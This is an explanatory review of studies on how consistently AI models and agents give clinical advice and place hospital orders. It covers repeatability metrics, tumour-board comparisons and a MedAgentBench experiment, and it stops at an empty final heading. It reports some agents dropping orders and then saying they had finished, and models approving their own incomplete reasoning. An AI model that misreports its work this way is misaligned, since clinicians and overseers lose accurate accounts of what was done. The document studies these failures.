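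When run once per patient, the two agents give wrong advice equally often, but their mistakes need different responses. The steady agent makes systematic errors, which recur on all or nearly all runs of a case, so running it again gives false reassurance. However, a tester with an answer key may find what the affected patients have in common, such as kidney disease, and the hospital can then stop using the agent for such patients. The erratic agent makes random errors, which appear on only some runs of a case. The hospital can't avoid these by excluding a group of patients, but after a wrong answer the next run is right 80% of the time, so disagreement between runs can serve as a warning. A majority vote over several runs would also improve the erratic agent's accuracy, but would leave the steady agent's at 80%.

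### Scoring the meaning of free text

The measures above work when an answer is chosen from a list, but treatment plans are written in prose. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) proposed scores for prose answers, using the FDA's two definitions.

Their semantic score compares meanings. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For $R$ runs with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_R$, the semantic repeatability score is the average cosine over all pairs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

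$$\tilde S_{\text{rpt}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\cos(e_r, e_s)\right)$$

The internal score uses the probabilities from which the software draws each token. At position $i$ of run $r$, it takes the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities $\pi_{r,i}(v)$ to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H_{r,i} = -\sum_{v}\pi_{r,i}(v)\log_2 \pi_{r,i}(v)$$

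The entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\log_2 k$ when all $k$ are equally likely. Averaging over the positions in each run and then over all runs gives $\bar H$, and the internal repeatability score is

$$\tilde H_{\text{rpt}} = 1 - \frac{\bar H}{\log_2 k}$$

For reproducibility, Shyr and colleagues used $P = 5$ prompts, each asking for a different style of reasoning. They averaged the vectors from each prompt into $\bar e^{(p)}$ and the entropies into $\bar H^{(p)}$, then compared the prompts in pairs:

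$$\tilde S_{\text{rpd}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{P(P-1)}\sum_{p<q}\cos(\bar e^{(p)}, \bar e^{(q)})\right)$$

$$\tilde H_{\text{rpd}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log_2 k}\cdot\frac{2}{P(P-1)}\sum_{p<q}\left|\bar H^{(p)} - \bar H^{(q)}\right|$$

The study tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and the very small Llama 3.2-1B on 518 exam questions and 90 real rare-disease cases. It ran every combination of question or case, prompt and model 100 times, at a temperature of 0.5 and with $k = 30$, which produced 912,000 replies. The scores varied less for the rare-disease cases than for the exam questions. A prompt asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which the model starts with a probability for each diagnosis and updates it, made the meaning of ChatGPT-4's replies more repeatable.

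Llama 3.2-1B had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets of cases. Shyr and colleagues suggest that a small model may be less tied to the pattern of a particular prompt. It may also write similar, generic replies whatever the prompt. The study didn't measure its accuracy.

The team found that repeatability and reproducibility generally did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. They could test this only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, using marks that physicians had given its answers in an earlier study. Correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases had similar repeatability scores for four of the five prompts, but with the intuitive reasoning prompt, correctly diagnosed cases had higher internal repeatability. Reproducibility was not significantly linked to accuracy. These results are a good reason not to use consistency as a substitute for an accuracy test, but they come from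 one old model and don't prove that the two are unrelated in general.

### What a similarity score can miss

A semantic similarity score near 1 shows that two replies are about the same thing, but they may still recommend different treatments. "Methotrexate 15 mg once a week" and "methotrexate 15 mg once a day" differ by one word, and the daily dose can kill. An embedding model encodes the whole reply as one vector, so two long plans that differ only in that word will probably get similar vectors. A dropped "not" or a misplaced decimal point causes the same problem.

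The internal score can also stay high when the drug changes, because it averages over every token. The earlier agent names drug A 73% of the time, and the entropy at that token is 0.84 bits. If the reply has 200 tokens and the entropy at all the others is zero, the average is 0.0042 bits and the score is above 0.999, even though two runs often name different drugs.

The reproducibility scores can be high even when the model's diagnoses are inconsistent. If two prompts each produce "pneumonia" on half of the runs and "pulmonary embolism" on the other half, their average vectors will be almost identical and the semantic score will be close to 1. If one prompt makes the model confident of pneumonia and another makes it equally confident of an embolism, the internal score will be perfect, because it compares only how uncertain the model is.

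A tester can avoid most of these problems by extracting the decisions from each plan (drug, dose, frequency, tests, admission) and scoring each field separately, using exact agreement or pairwise disagreement. This takes more work than comparing embeddings, and someone has to decide which differences matter, since switching between two equivalent antibiotics may be harmless but a tenfold change in dose is not.

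### The most accurate ECG reader was the least consistent

Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, measured both accuracy and repeatability. They showed 13 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to five models through their ordinary web interfaces, five times each. The models answered six questions, such as whether the rhythm was regular, by choosing from fixed options.

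| Model | Accuracy | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | 64.9% | 0.030 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 0.513 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64.4% | 0.605 |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.2% | 0.198 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3% | 0.727 |

ERNIE 5.0 was the most accurate model and the least consistent, while Claude Opus 4.6 was the least accurate and the most consistent. But ERNIE's lead in accuracy is tiny. With only 13 independent ECGs, Stelling and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 24 percentage points in either direction, so the accuracy ranking could easily change with another set. Comparing the models in the top three rows is more informative, because they had almost the same accuracy but kappas ranging from 0.03 to 0.6.

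Some of the low kappas may reflect the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because most cases fall into one category. Eleven of the 13 rhythms were regular, and ChatGPT-5.3 scored only 0.126 on the question about regularity, though it scored well on most of the others.

All five models scored below the 75.6% that a program would have scored by always picking the most common answer to each question. That program would also have given identical answers on every run, but it would have missed both of the irregular rhythms. The models were weakest on the part of the trace that shows a heart attack or poor blood supply to the heart, where accuracy ranged from 20.0% to 41.5%. The study tested image reading by general-purpose chatbots, and an agent that received a cardiologist's written report might do much better.

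### Models that agree with themselves can repeat more mistakes

Self-consistency can also mean that a model applies an idea the same way when it writes an answer and when it checks one. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They asked a model to produce something with a stated property, then asked it whether its output had that property. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. Some models did not choose "none of the above".

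The clinical part of the study used a collection of mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how often each model reproduced these mistakes and compared that rate with the model's self-consistency. Models with higher self-consistency repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for medical exam scores. A model that scored 0.1 higher on self-consistency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, had roughly 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

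The link holds across models, but once the analysis accounted for which model was answering, a model's self-consistency on a topic such as triage didn't predict whether it made more mistakes on that topic. The evidence therefore comes mainly from differences among ten models, and it can't show that self-consistency causes errors.

Much of the effect comes from one of the twelve tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig connect this to a common triage mistake, in which a model gives roughly the right advice but leaves out the warning signs that should send a patient to hospital. A model that approves its own incomplete reasoning could plausibly leave out those signs and then find nothing wrong when it checks its answer. The researchers also caution that their tests don't fully separate self-consistency from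 a tendency to answer yes.

The model does a different task in each half of a test, so this kind of self-consistency isn't repeatability in the FDA's sense. Still, the result suggests that a hospital choosing between two models shouldn't assume the more self-consistent one is safer.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, offer a way to put systematic and random errors on one scale. They split a model's error into two parts:

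$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its answers vary but their average is right.

The steady and erratic agents show how the split works. If each run scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the error is the squared distance from 1, both agents have an average error of 0.2. The steady agent's answers for a given patient never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0. The erratic agent's average score for each patient is 0.8, so its squared bias is $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$ and its variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 80%. Other versions of the split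 compare the most common answer with the right one, and would attribute all of the erratic agent's error to variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts, although accuracy was similar.

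None of these tests involved treating a patient. If the pattern carries over, a diagnostic agent's mistakes should vary more from run to run on long, difficult cases than on simple ones. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which small differences at each of ten decisions added up over a case.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones. This share can rise even when the amount of random error falls. If a model's total error falls from 20% to 5% while the share due to variance rises from 50% to 80%, the error due to variance falls from 10% to 4%.

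The study originally called its measure "incoherence", and that word drew much of the criticism. In ordinary English an incoherent agent rambles or works against itself, but the erratic agent could follow a sensible plan on every run and still score 80%. RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the study mixed the two senses when it drew conclusions about future AI. The post pointed out that a model that was almost never wrong could count as highly incoherent, while a broken one that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, but accepted that the study could have honestly reported the finding on task length.

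In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and in their summary Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. In another reply, a member of the team defended the task-length result as extremely robust.

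*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, also on LessWrong, makes the more practical objection that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. The same objection applies to a diagnostic agent, because one can't tell from the score alone whether the agent's variance comes from sampling, rounding or a changed search result.

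## How often does the advice change when the same case is repeated, and are doctors steadier?

The simplest way to measure how often the advice changes is to give a model the same written case in separate sessions and compare its recommendations. The model has no tools and places no orders, so any change must come from the model or the service that runs it. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models changed their advice on almost none to about a third of repeats, and advice seems least stable when the decision is close. It is harder to tell whether doctors are steadier, because the studies that include them mostly compare different doctors with each other.

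### Four close decisions on a hospital ward

*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on four decisions that hospital doctors often face and that have no single right answer. Each model was given each decision in five separate sessions, for a total of 120 replies. Five of the models were general-purpose (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The sixth was OpenEvidence, a service built for medical questions.

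Each vignette required a choice between two actions. The last column counts each model once, using the recommendation it gave in most of its five runs.

| Decision | Why it is close | How the six models split |
|---|---|---|
| Give blood to a patient with borderline haemoglobin, or observe | Low haemoglobin can strain the heart, but a transfusion can cause reactions and fluid overload | 4 transfuse, 2 observe |
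| Restart a blood thinner after bleeding in the gut, or hold it | Restarting risks another bleed, and waiting risks a clot | 3 restart, 3 hold |
| Send a patient home despite a modest rise in creatinine, or delay | The rise may settle by itself or may be the start of kidney injury | 3 discharge, 3 delay |
| "Bridge" a high-risk patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban and needs a procedure, or don't | A short-acting blood thinner covers the gap while apixaban is paused, but adds to the risk of bleeding | 1 bridge, 5 don't |

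Across the four decisions, 31 of the 60 pairs of models disagree. The advice doctors see would therefore often depend on which model their hospital chose.

The models also gave different answers when the same case was repeated. Landon and colleagues scored each model's consistency as the share of its five runs that gave its most common answer, and the lowest score was 0.60. With two options and five runs, that is the lowest score possible, because one option is always chosen at least three times. In a three-to-two split, 6 of the 10 pairs of runs give different answers.

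Five runs are too few to show how undecided such a model is. A coin would split three to two in 62.5% of sets of five tosses, but a model that gives one recommendation 80% of the time would also do so in about 26% of sets. Five runs per vignette are also too few to confirm that a model is steady. OpenEvidence was the steadiest of the six and gave the most concrete recommendations, while every other model changed its answer on at least one vignette. But a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time has a 36% chance of never changing it on any of the four vignettes. OpenEvidence was probably steadier than the others on these questions, though the study can't show by how much, or whether its steady answers were better.

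### Newer models and real cancer patients

All six of those models are now old, and four vignettes are a small sample. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 107 real cases, mostly cancers of the pancreas and bile ducts. Every case had been discussed at a South Korean hospital's tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists and radiologists agree on a treatment. The researchers gave each model a written summary of what the board knew before the meeting and asked it to choose surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance or further tests. They submitted every summary four times, always in a new session with the service's memory switched off.

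| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | Pairs of answers that disagreed | Fleiss' kappa | First answer matched the board | Average match over four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 12.9% | 0.74 | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 25.5% | 0.54 | 68.2% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 26.0% | 0.57 | 48.6% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 32.2% | 0.43 | 72.9% | 64.3% |

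If a doctor had asked GPT-5.2 about one of these patients twice, there would have been about a one in four chance that it recommended a different type of treatment the second time. Two answers are fairly likely to agree by chance here, because the board chose chemotherapy for 72% of the patients.

The last two columns show how much a single run can mislead a buyer. GPT-4o matched the board most often on first answers, but Gemini 3 Pro matched it most often over all four answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the board on 48.6% of first answers and on about 63% of later ones. Sampling alone would rarely produce such a one-sided shift. The queries to that model took about a month, so the provider may have changed something during that time.

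Jo and colleagues classified each plan by its first treatment, so a change from "surgery" to "chemotherapy" sometimes means that the model recommended both treatments each time but reversed their order. The order still matters to a patient who expects an operation next week. OpenAI's service also chose between a fast and a slower reasoning version of GPT-5.2 for each query, and users couldn't see which one answered. Some of the changes attributed to GPT-5.2 may therefore be differences between the two versions. Doctors who use the same website wouldn't know which version answered either.

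A model can change its advice between runs even when it has been given the guidelines. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) loaded German, European and American cancer guidelines into a version of GPT-5.4 Thinking and asked what treatment 30 patients should have after surgery. It ran each case three times on different days, and all three runs agreed in 61 of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline set (67.8%). This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Jo and colleagues, because a treatment plan after surgery has more parts than a choice among five categories, and three runs had to match instead of two.

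### Whether to see a doctor at all

The largest of these tests used a simpler question. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 OpenAI models 45 symptom descriptions that real people had posted online and asked whether the person needed emergency care, needed a non-urgent appointment or could wait at home. They gave each model each description ten times, at a temperature of 1.

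Kappa ranged from 0.65 for GPT-5 with reasoning to 0.97 for GPT-4.5, with no clear trend from older to newer models. Agreement was lower with reasoning than without it in GPT-5.2, the most recent model (0.85 versus 0.93), in GPT-5.1 (0.69 versus 0.89) and, slightly, in GPT-5 (0.65 versus 0.68). This fits the earlier evidence that small differences can grow more over a long chain of written reasoning.

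The model o4-mini-high gave the right advice on some runs and the wrong advice on others for 20 of the 45 descriptions (44%). GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 5, but it was wrong on every run for 22, so its steadiness was no advantage. The 44% also depends on the number of runs. If a model gives a different answer on only 6% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one change is 46% with ten runs and 11% with two.

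Differences in method may also explain why older studies conflict. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a 2026 review, cites one study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across identical queries, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100% consistent on head and neck cancers. The review attributes the difference to the models. But "fully consistent" can mean the same drug at the same dose or just the same type of treatment, and a fairly steady model could score low under a strict definition.

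### Lists that leave out different things

When a reply contains several pieces of advice, the advice can change even if the number of pieces stays the same. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT-5.5 could help surgeons prepare to talk about costs, using the records of patients about to have a knee replacement. They ran 24 of the 80 cases three times each.

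In one task, the model marked 17 facts, such as diabetes or previous knee surgery, as present or absent in each record. Any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of these marks. The model therefore read the records in nearly the same way each time, but this agreement does not measure whether treatment advice would be equally stable.

In the other task, the model listed points for the surgeon to raise, such as the possibility that poor blood sugar control would delay the operation. Experts had decided beforehand on 180 necessary points for the 24 patients. The model covered 149, 151 and 150 of them in its three runs, but only 126 (70%) appeared in all three, while 171 appeared in at least one. Most of the points it missed in one run therefore appeared in another, so a tester who looked only at the totals would have overestimated its stability.

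The reviewers also checked the lists for harmful content, which included invented facts, unsupported conclusions, false reassurance and advice outside the model's role. They found it in three or four of the 24 patients' lists on each run, and for three patients it appeared on some runs but not others.

An extreme case comes from *Stochastic Incompleteness* (Laxman, 2026), which took eight models through a long conversation about one heart attack patient, 50 times each, and asked for a summary at the end. Llama 4 Scout named the blocked artery in 22% of its summaries, although it identified the artery correctly when asked directly. The test covered one patient and asked for summaries instead of advice, so it can't show how often a treatment plan would have such a gap. But it shows that an omission can be random, and that a reader can't spot it by checking what the summary says, since the statements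 in this test were all true.

Models also change their answers to exam questions, which are a more controlled test. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* (2026) tested models including ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash on thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. Answers matched across sessions for 93% to 95% of single-choice questions but 72% to 84% of multiple-choice questions, which presumably allow several right options. Small chances of a change add up over several options, as they did over the ten decisions in an agent's run. A treatment plan with several drugs, tests and follow-up visits gives a model at least as many chances to differ.

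### Why close decisions change more often

In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, Subedi (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the models in the ward study by Landon and colleagues. Subedi wrote 52 cases from clinical reference works, covering conditions such as appendicitis, stroke and strep throat. Both models gave the same diagnosis every time an identical case was repeated, though not always when the wording changed. In the ward study, by contrast, each of the two models changed its recommendation at least once when the same case was repeated.

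Subedi attributes the perfect score partly to the models' "deterministic nature", but chat services normally choose words partly at random. A more likely reason is that a case written from a reference work points strongly to one diagnosis. By the earlier formula, two runs at a temperature of 1 will differ about 3.5% of the time if the top two options are 4 points apart, and half the time if they are tied.

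A decision that doctors find close will often be close for a model too. The model learned from guidelines, articles and case reports, and if these disagree about when to restart a blood thinner after a bleed, it is likely to give substantial probability to both restarting and waiting. A reasoning model's choice may depend on what it happens to write first. For example, it could be more likely to recommend restarting the drug if its reasoning opens with the danger of a stroke than if it opens with the recent bleed.

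Some evidence from the cancer studies supports this, although it concerns agreement with experts rather than between runs. In Krollmann and colleagues' study, the model's majority answer fully matched the German guidelines for all ten patients with stage I disease and for 11 of the 20 with more advanced disease. The tumour board and the model also tended to depart from the guidelines on the same patients. Jo and colleagues found 17 patients for whom the first answers of all four models differed from the board's decision. None of the 17 was among the 31 patients for whom one of the main options was already ruled out because surgeons considered their tumours impossible to remove.

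However, a model can strongly favor one answer to a question that divides doctors, as OpenEvidence may have done. It can also change its answer between runs on a question that any specialist would find easy, because it learned too little about the condition. A consistent answer is therefore only weak evidence that a case is simple.

### When a change is not a mistake

If either transfusion or observation is reasonable for a patient with borderline haemoglobin, a model that recommends each on different runs hasn't made an error. Counting every change as a fault would push developers towards a model that always recommends the same option, which would raise its score without improving patients' care.

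Changes between acceptable options still cause trouble. If a doctor on the morning shift is advised to hold a blood thinner and a colleague in the evening is advised to restart it, the patient may receive a muddled mix of two sensible plans. Each doctor also sees only one answer, usually with a persuasive argument. Jo and colleagues looked closely at the explanations in four cases and found them fluent and clinically phrased whether or not the recommendation matched the board's. A more useful reply would present the decision as close and list the facts that could change it, such as how severe the bleed was. That reply could stay the same on every run even if the model's final preference didn't.

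Other changes are clearly errors. Kopka and colleagues included two emergencies, and GPT-5 failed to recommend emergency care in 2 of 20 runs without reasoning and 3 of 20 with it. All the other models recommended it every time. Two emergencies are too few to show how often GPT-5 would miss one in general, but no doctor would consider less urgent care an acceptable alternative. Krollmann and colleagues graded 90 single runs against the German guidelines and found 14 major departures. Six recommended too much treatment, six too little, and two gave no definite recommendation.

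To separate variation from error, testers can ask clinicians to list the acceptable options for each case before any model receives it. A change from one listed option to another counts as variation, and a change to an unlisted option counts as an error. The agreement rates above mostly mix the two, so a change rate of 25% doesn't mean that 25% of the advice was wrong.

### One doctor twice, or many doctors once

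In a post for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the team behind the ward study wrote that disagreement between the six models was not entirely surprising, because six doctors would probably disagree too. They were more surprised that a model would change its own answer. Their expectations are reasonable, but the study included no doctors, so it didn't test how often doctors disagree with each other or change their own answers.

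Researchers distinguish between inter-observer variation, in which two radiologists read the same scan differently, and intra-observer variation, in which one radiologist reads the same scan differently on two occasions. Variation between reruns of one model is like intra-observer variation, and variation between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro is like inter-observer variation. Comparing the steadiness of models and doctors means little if the models' figure measures one kind of variation and the doctors' figure measures the other.

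Radiologists and pathologists sometimes change their minds when they see an old image again, so perfect repeatability would be an unfair standard for a model. Treatment decisions are harder to test this way because a doctor may remember an unusual patient and repeat the earlier answer to appear consistent. Researchers therefore need to leave a long interval or disguise the case. A model in a new session has no record of its earlier answer if the service's memory is off. No doctor judged the same case twice in the repeated-run studies above. In the two cancer studies, for instance, each tumour board decided once per patient.

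In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of doctors' ratings with the spread of models' ratings. They reused a 2017 survey in which 137 primary care doctors read about two patients and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive services, such as cancer screening and advice on diet. The doctors rated each patient once for a 40-minute visit and once for a short visit with only five minutes for prevention. The researchers gave the same survey to seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 137 times, playing a different imaginary doctor each time, with a stated age, sex and amount of experience.

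The table gives the median standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how far they typically lay from their average.

| Patient and visit | Models | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, long visit | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Patient 1, short visit | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| Patient 2, long visit | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Patient 2, short visit | 0.53 | 1.33 |

The models' ratings varied much less. Both groups varied more on short visits, when they had to choose between services that were all worth discussing. This again suggests that closer choices produce more variation.

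But the doctors' figures measure differences between 137 people. They include each doctor's own wavering, which the survey couldn't separate from lasting differences of opinion:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all ratings}} = \sigma^2_{\text{between doctors}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a doctor}}$$

For patient 1's short visit, the doctors' total variance is 1.39², or about 1.93. The models' variance is 0.55², or about 0.30, which is 16% of the doctors' total. A typical doctor would therefore be steadier than a typical model only if wavering accounts for less than 16% of the variance among the doctors. For patient 1's long visit, the threshold is 27%. These thresholds are rough because they use medians, but they show that the survey is compatible with either doctors or models being steadier.

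The prompts described a different imaginary doctor each time, so the models' figures don't come from exact repeats either. Some of the variation may come from those descriptions, and a model given exactly the same prompt 137 times would probably vary even less. That would lower the break-even points and make it more likely that the model is steadier than a single doctor on this task. But rating a list of familiar services is quite different from choosing between surgery and chemotherapy, where GPT-5.2 changed its answer on more than a fifth of repeats.

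### One model in every clinic

A model's habits can affect more patients than one doctor's, because many clinics may use the same model. Avnat and colleagues found that 38% of real doctors gave a high rating to advice on diet, exercise and weight during short visits, compared with 8.8% of the models' imaginary doctors. A patient who saw three randomly chosen doctors from the survey would have had a 76% chance of meeting at least one who gave such advice high priority. If all three doctors followed the models instead, the chance would be about 24%, assuming the three answers were independent, and lower if the model tended to repeat itself for the same patient.

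Less variety can also be an improvement. In three of the four scenarios, four of the seven models chose services that would add more years of life per service than the doctors' choices, according to the survey's estimates. If a model consistently makes good choices, every clinic using it benefits, including those whose doctors would have chosen badly on their own.

A hospital can spot a doctor who too rarely restarts blood thinners after a bleed by comparing that doctor with colleagues, but the comparison won't reveal much if they all consult the same model. A second opinion also loses some of its value, because the second doctor may have asked the same model. Doctors tend to change their practice one at a time, but a provider that updates its model could change the advice on blood thinners on the same day in every hospital that uses it.

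## What happens when the agent places orders as well as giving advice?

A doctor who gets conflicting advice from a chatbot still decides what to enter in the patient's record. When a diagnostic agent can place orders, its conclusion from a single run becomes an order for a test, drug, referral or procedure, and nobody sees what another run would have ordered. Placing orders also creates new ways to fail, such as recommending a referral but never placing it, or sending it to an address where the hospital's system rejects it.

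Most tests of agents that place orders record only whether each task succeeded. In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues published an experiment that compared the orders themselves across identical runs. They found large differences, but only in two small models. Several teams have repeated runs with stronger agents, but nearly all compared success rates.

### Fifty tasks, five runs each

The study used MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that Jiang and colleagues published in 2025. The agent works with a copy of a hospital record system that follows FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data. It can look something up, send a new entry to the record server, or finish with an answer. Five of the ten task types can call for a new entry:

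- recording a measurement, such as blood pressure
- placing a referral
- ordering magnesium if the patient's last level is recent and low
- ordering potassium and a follow-up blood test if the last potassium level is low
- ordering a new HbA1c test, which reflects blood sugar over the past few months, if the last result is more than a year old.

Bellibatlu and colleagues counted all of these entries as orders, including the measurements. They ran ten tasks of each type five times with each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. The models have about 4 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers without sending records to an outside company. The patient, prompt and settings stayed the same within each set of five runs.

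### When two orders count as the same

Two orders can differ in their text and still lead staff to do the same thing, so the result depends on the rule for comparing them. Under the study's strict rule, two runs match only if they sent the same set of orders, with identical contents, to the same addresses on the server, so a run that sent nothing doesn't match one that sent a referral. The rule would count even a changed time stamp as a difference, but no task had runs that differed only in time stamps or status fields.

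A looser rule compares only the clinical content: the code for the test, referral or drug, any recorded value, and the dose, unit, rate and route. It ignores the readable label beside each code. For example, one run labelled a referral "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and another "Orthopedic surgery referral", but both used the same code. Counting labels would have raised the number of Llama tasks with changed content from 28 to 33 at a temperature of 0.7, and from none to 10 at 0.05. The rule also leaves out runs that sent nothing, so a dropped order doesn't count as a changed one.

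### What changed from run to run

The table counts tasks, except in the rows with percentages. A task appears in the lower rows only if the agent placed an order on at least one of its five runs.

| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed (strict rule) | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
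| Order dropped on some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Code, value, drug or dose changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed but the score didn't | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Pairs of runs whose orders differed | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

At a temperature of 0.7, Llama's orders differed between runs in every task where it placed any. The clinical content changed in 28 of these 43 tasks: the code in 23, a recorded value in 18, the drug in 5 and the dose in 3, with more than one of these changing in some tasks. In seven of the 43 tasks, Llama placed an order on only one run, so there was no other order to compare it with. Excluding those, the clinical content changed in 28 of 36 tasks.

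One task involved a blood pressure of 118/77. On one run, Llama entered the whole reading under the code for systolic pressure, the upper figure. On two other runs it used the code for diastolic pressure, the lower figure, entering 118 once and 77 once. A diastolic pressure of 77 is normal, but 118 would suggest severe high blood pressure, so a doctor who relied on that entry might treat a problem the patient doesn't have. In a magnesium task, one run requested a gram of the drug and another added a measurement to the record instead.

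Dropped orders are harder to notice than wrong ones because they leave no entry to check. The 26 Llama tasks with a dropped order had 130 runs in total, and 72 of those runs sent no order. In 61 of the 72, the agent reported that it had finished. Another 7 ended on a badly formed command, and 4 reached the limit of eight turns.

Placing no order is sometimes correct, for instance when the potassium level is normal. But the right answer to a task is the same on all five runs, so if only some runs place an order, at least one run is wrong. This inconsistency is more serious than the changes between transfusion and observation in the ward study, where either choice could be reasonable.

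These differences often did not show in the score. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, all five runs failed but their orders differed. Qwen failed every run of all ten referral tasks at 0.7, and its orders varied in each task. In three of those tasks, it sent the referral in four runs but failed to send it in the other, because it wrote the request in a broken format and repeated the mistake when it retried. A developer who saw only that all five runs had failed would probably look for one fault and miss the other.

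Qwen's lower rates don't show that it is the safer model. The study measures how often orders differ only in tasks where the model placed orders, and Qwen placed none in 30 of the 50 tasks at either temperature. Qwen failed every run of the ten HbA1c tasks and never ordered a test in them. If a patient needed that test, the omission would be a systematic error that a measure of consistency would miss.

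Llama's increase from 11 tasks to 43 also needs careful interpretation, because most of it came from tasks where Llama placed orders only at the higher temperature. Still, 20 tasks had orders at both temperatures. In 10 of those, the orders were stable at 0.05 and varied at 0.7, and none showed the reverse pattern.

### Orders sent to the wrong address

In 12 of Llama's tasks and 8 of Qwen's at the higher temperature, the agent sent an order to different addresses on different runs. On some runs it used the server's address for referrals and test requests, and on others it used the general address and named the type of order in the contents. Some record servers can identify the type automatically, and with those the difference would be harmless.

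Bellibatlu and colleagues tested both addresses on the record server that comes with MedAgentBench by sending the same order to each. At the specific address, the server returned "201 Created" and added the order to the record, but at the general address it returned "400 Bad Request" and added nothing.

The agents never saw that refusal. MedAgentBench doesn't pass new entries on to its server, because restarting the server with a clean record takes about 90 seconds. It checks only that the entry is in a readable format, then replies that the order succeeded. Jiang and colleagues disclose this in their paper, but the agent doesn't have that information and gets the same reply whether the server would accept or reject the order. The final score was stricter, and none of the 251 runs that passed had sent an order to an address the server would refuse.

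In a hospital, the agent would receive the error message and might resend the order correctly, so the study's rate of misdirected orders could be higher than the rate of orders lost this way in practice. An agent that drops an order without trying to send it gets no error message in either setting.

### How far these results carry

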